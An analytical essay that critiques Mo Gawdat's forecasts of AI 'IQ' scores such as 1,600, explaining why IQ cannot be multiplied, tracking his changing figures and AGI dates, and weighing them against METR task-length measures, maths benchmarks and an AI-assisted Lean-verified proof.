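Gawdat's forecast depends on multiplying a language model's IQ score, so even a sound score would not be enough to support it. According to The Singju Post's transcript of the June 2023 interview, he said that GPT-4 was ten times smarter than GPT-3.5 after only a few months. He said that the same improvement in the next model would give it an IQ of 1,600, and that this could be a few months away. He then asked listeners to picture Einstein explaining relativity to someone with an IQ in the 70s, who would not understand him, and said that everyone would be in that position with a machine "10x Einstein".

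Gawdat gave no measurement for the first tenfold step, and he predicted a second from that step alone. He also changed the starting point. Ten times ChatGPT's supposed 155 is 1,550. His figure of 1,600, which he had already given GPT-4 itself in Edinburgh, is ten times Einstein's 160. He put "the dumbest person on the planet" in the 70s, but about 180 million people would score below 70.

### Ten times an IQ

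Multiplying a measurement makes sense only on a ratio scale, which has a true zero. A ten-metre rope is ten times as long as a one-metre rope, whether we measure in metres or feet. The Celsius scale has no true zero, so 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68 and 50.

IQ has the same limitation. A score of 0 would mean a result 6.67 standard deviations below the average, not an absence of intelligence, and the formula allows scores below that. The average of 100 and the standard deviation of 15 are conventions. If psychologists had chosen 500 and 100 instead, Einstein's supposed score of 160 would be 900, and ten times that would be 9,000, which converts back to an ordinary IQ of 1,375. "Ten times Einstein" is therefore 1,600 or 1,375, depending on the convention.

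On the usual scale, the position of an IQ of 1,600 is

z = (1,600 − 100) / 15 = 100

An IQ of 1,600 would be 100 standard deviations above the average. On the bell curve, about 1 person in 10²¹⁷⁴ would score that high or higher. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no population could be large enough to include such a person. Since an IQ is a rank among people, a score of 1,600 doesn't describe anything.

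The rule also fails in reverse. If GPT-4 had an IQ of 155 and was ten times smarter than GPT-3.5, then GPT-3.5 had an IQ of 15.5. Only about 1 person in 110 million would score that low, yet a version of GPT-3.5 scored 143 for verbal comprehension when Galatzer-Levy and colleagues tested it. If the 155 belonged to GPT-3.5 instead, then GPT-4 already had an IQ of 1,550 in March 2023, and nobody should have been able to follow what it told its paying subscribers.

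An IQ score expresses rarity, so we could try applying "ten times" to that. A score ten times rarer than 160 is about 168. A person with that score would be extraordinary, but nobody would expect Einstein to find them incomprehensible.

In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Brock (2026) rejects the idea that intelligence comes in quantities, arguing that nobody has justified it. He cites the psychologist Edwin Boring's 1923 definition of intelligence as "what the tests test". By that definition an IQ of 1,600 is meaningless, since no test goes anywhere near it. But we can reject Gawdat's multiplication without going as far as Brock, because IQ isn't a ratio scale, even if someone may yet find one for intelligence.

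### From 1,500 to 60,000

Gawdat has continued to use IQ figures in talks and interviews, but he has applied them to different things.

| Date | IQ points | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1,600 | The next model, perhaps months away |
| September 2023 | 1,500 | AI within a decade |
| August 2025 | 50 to 80 | What he gains by working with AI |
| August 2025 | 4,000 | What everyone might gain in three years |
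| August 2025 | 60,000 | A future AI that people can no longer help |
| June 2026 | 100 | What a person can gain from AI |
| December 2026 | 250 | A task for students who may use AI |

The two accounts of Gawdat's Nordic Business Forum talk differ on when AI would reach an IQ of 1,500. Verdict reports a decade, while Solis reports "within a few years". Both are much later than the few months Gawdat had suggested in June. Solis also reports that Gawdat expected similar tenfold steps for GPT-5 and GPT-6, which would give GPT-6 an IQ of 15,500. Solis puts Elon Musk's IQ at an estimated 155 to 180 but cites no test, so Gawdat's comparison of GPT-4 with Musk is no better supported than the one with Einstein.

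By August 2025, Gawdat was talking about "borrowing" IQ points, meaning the intelligence a person gains by working with AI. In The Singju Post's *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* (2025), a transcript of another interview with Bartlett, he explains how he arrived at 50 to 80 points. He had worked with people whose IQs were that much higher than his, and with AI he could now hold his own among them. The figure is hard to believe as a measurement. Even if Gawdat's own IQ were only 100, a colleague with 80 more points would score 180, and only about 400 people alive would score that high.

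His start-up, Emma Love, is better evidence that AI has made him more productive. In 2025 he said that he was building it with a tiny team and many AIs, and that it would once have needed 350 developers. In September 2026 he told a conference in Barcelona that the work would have taken about 400 engineers four years if he had started in 2022 (Vlachakis, *Mo Gawdat*, 2026). These are Gawdat's own estimates, but they are in engineers and years, which we can count.

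The figure of 250 also dates from the 2025 interview, where Gawdat said that an AI with an IQ of 250 would be superintelligent if the smartest human had 200. Temerkhan reports that in Baku he used it to describe the difficulty of a task. A "105 IQ task" could mean, for example, a question that people with an IQ of 105 get right half the time. Nobody could calibrate a "250 IQ task" that way, because only about 1 person in 10²³ would have such an IQ. Gawdat then suggested giving students a problem that humanity has never solved, which makes his point without an IQ figure.

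Gawdat's newest book, *Alive* (2026), focuses less on how intelligent machines will become. He wrote it with an AI character called Trixie, and the publisher promotes it as a "survival guide" for people living with AI.

### "IQ is exponential"

In the 2025 interview, Gawdat said that 50 borrowed points are enormous "because IQ is exponential", so that the last 50 are bigger than his entire IQ. There is some truth in this, since high scores become rare at an increasing rate. Reaching 115 is about three times rarer than reaching 100, but reaching 160 is about 43 times rarer than reaching 145. However, these ratios measure how many people reach each score, not how much more able they are.

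Gawdat treats IQ as linear in his own percentages. He said that borrowing 50 points on top of 100 is "30%" and that borrowing 100 is "50%", or "basically doubling" his intelligence. These percentages are roughly the borrowed points' share of the total (50 out of 150 and 100 out of 200). If the last 50 points were bigger than the first 100, borrowing 50 would already more than double his intelligence.

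The choice of scale matters because Gawdat uses borrowed IQ points to argue that people will become equal. Today, he says, a lead of 20 or 30 points makes a difference. If everyone could borrow 4,000 points, one person would have 4,100 and another 4,130, and the gap would hardly matter.

This works only on a linear scale. To see what happens on an exponential one, suppose that ability doubles with every 50 points, the slowest growth consistent with his remark. Then

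ratio of abilities = 2^(difference in IQ / 50)

The table compares the two scales.

| Comparison | Linear scale | Doubling every 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| 130 with 100 | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 4,130 with 4,100 | 1.007 times | 1.5 times |
| 1,600 with 100 | 16 times | 1 billion times |

On the exponential scale, a 30-point lead is the same advantage at 4,100 as at 100, so borrowing doesn't make people more equal. The last row also conflicts with his dates. An IQ of 1,600 would make a machine a billion times as able as an average person, which his book predicts for 2045, yet in 2023 he thought 1,600 might be months away. On the linear scale, a machine a billion times smarter than average would need an IQ of 100 billion, far above even his 60,000.

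Gawdat could still be right about equality for a different reason. He expects an "era of augmented intelligence", in which people work with AI, and then an "era of machine mastery", in which AI does the whole job. Once people contribute nothing to the work, how clever they are makes little difference. Until then, skilled people may get more out of the same AI than others. Access may also be unequal, since Gawdat expects the owners of the AI platforms to keep most of the money and power.

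### The dates

Gawdat's predicted dates have moved both earlier and later. According to the book-summary service Shortform, *Scary Smart* predicted that machines would become more intelligent than people, perhaps as soon as 2029. In June 2023 he said that AI would reshape the world in 2025 or 2026, not 2040. That September, Beatriz Valle, an analyst at the research company GlobalData, told Verdict that he had set 2037 as the cutoff for AGI. She called deep learning's capabilities "staggering", but doubted his certainty and wondered why he had chosen that year.

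In August 2025, Gawdat said that in 2023 he had predicted AGI for 2027, and that he now expected it by 2026 at the latest. Later in the same conversation, he said, "I've always said AGI is 25-26". By June 2026, he was predicting it by the end of 2027. These dates are early but not extreme. *AI is gutting workforces* (Burleigh, 2025) notes that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI to outpace people by 2030.

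His definition of AGI has also shifted. He defines it as AI that is better than humans at any task humans can do, but he also says "my AGI has already happened", because AI is better than he is at everything he can do. An AI could meet that second standard without being able to do manual work such as fixing a boiler. In the 2025 interview he thought robots would need another four to five years to replace manual workers, so by that estimate AGI in the first sense could not have been due in 2026.

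According to Vlachakis, Gawdat said in Barcelona that waiting for AGI is the biggest mistake, because AI only has to outperform the average colleague and already does. This may be good advice for a company, but it makes his forecast almost impossible to test. In his account, AGI has either already arrived or will arrive soon, and we shouldn't wait for it in either case.

He also acknowledged in Barcelona that most people had not yet seen the changes in the headlines. Businesses had few real applications for AI agents, and the jobs lost so far were mainly in call centres, where several companies had lost money and customers and brought people back. Gawdat attributed this to insiders being about a year ahead of everyone else, because it takes that long to turn new capabilities into easy-to-use products. He now expects the world to be unrecognisable by the end of 2027.

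### What the numbers are for

In 2026 Gawdat said it makes no difference whether AI is a billion times smarter than people or only twice as smart. If so, his general warning depends only on the claim that AI will become clearly better than people at the things that give them control over the world, not on any of the large numbers.

The numbers make the warning more persuasive, because 1,600 beside Einstein's 160 is easier to picture than "significantly smarter" and sounds like a measurement. They matter more for his specific conclusions. His argument about equality depends on how many IQ points people can borrow, and his argument that people won't understand AI depends on how far ahead it is. An AI only twice as smart as we are might have no trouble explaining itself.

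### Progress since 2023

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 26 months after Gawdat said it could be a few months away. His timing was wrong, and it was the only part of this forecast that anyone could check, because no test could have given GPT-5 an IQ of 1,600. On the ten-ability profile by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5's total was roughly double GPT-4's, not ten times as high.

Still, measures with clearer units show that AI has improved very fast. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that this length rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026, on newer and harder tasks. The length is doubling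 about every 3.6 months.

Hours do form a ratio scale, so "ten times" is meaningful here. At METR's rate, a tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, or about a year. This is the closest thing to evidence for Gawdat's tenfold steps, but it mostly covers software tasks, and a model that can do ten-hour tasks isn't necessarily ten times smarter than one that can do one-hour tasks.

Scores in mathematics have risen similarly. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. Tier 4 can't measure another large gain, because almost none of its problems are left to solve.

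Whether such progress will continue is less certain. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, recalls that OpenAI went from having models good at grade-school maths to announcing a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in three years. But he is sceptical of extending the trend, because the more you know, the harder it is to learn more.

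Gawdat would probably reply that AI now helps to build its successors. In 2025 he pointed to Google's AlphaEvolve, in which AI agents find problems in computer code, propose solutions and assess them, and argued that every competitor would have to copy the method. This gives him a reason, missing from his 2023 argument, to expect further large steps. METR's results also favour him so far, because progress has sped up since March 2025, when METR estimated the doubling time at about seven months.

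### Whether people could follow a smarter machine

Gawdat fears that people will have no idea what a smarter machine is talking about, and one expert has since fallen behind an AI much as he predicted. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

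Even so, other mathematicians did not have to trust Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release. A checking program doesn't have to be as intelligent as the proof's author, since it only has to confirm that each step obeys the rules. This check establishes that the proof is correct, but mathematicians may need much longer to understand why it works.

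Gawdat has also given a reason why a smarter machine could be easier to understand. In 2025 he suggested that two superintelligent AIs could explain string theory better than any physicist, because they would combine knowledge of physics with skill in language. He also leaves teaching out of his relativity example. Physics students learn relativity every year, though few are as intelligent as Einstein.

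Most decisions, however, are harder to check than a proof. No program can confirm step by step that a company should close a factory. People may also stop checking decisions that they could understand. Gawdat recalled that when Google's systems requested another server, the staff installed it without wanting to object or verify, because they assumed the code's decision was better than theirs. In Barcelona he cited Google's advertising auctions, which by 2007 were running too fast for anyone to intervene. Both systems were far less capable than the models of 2026.
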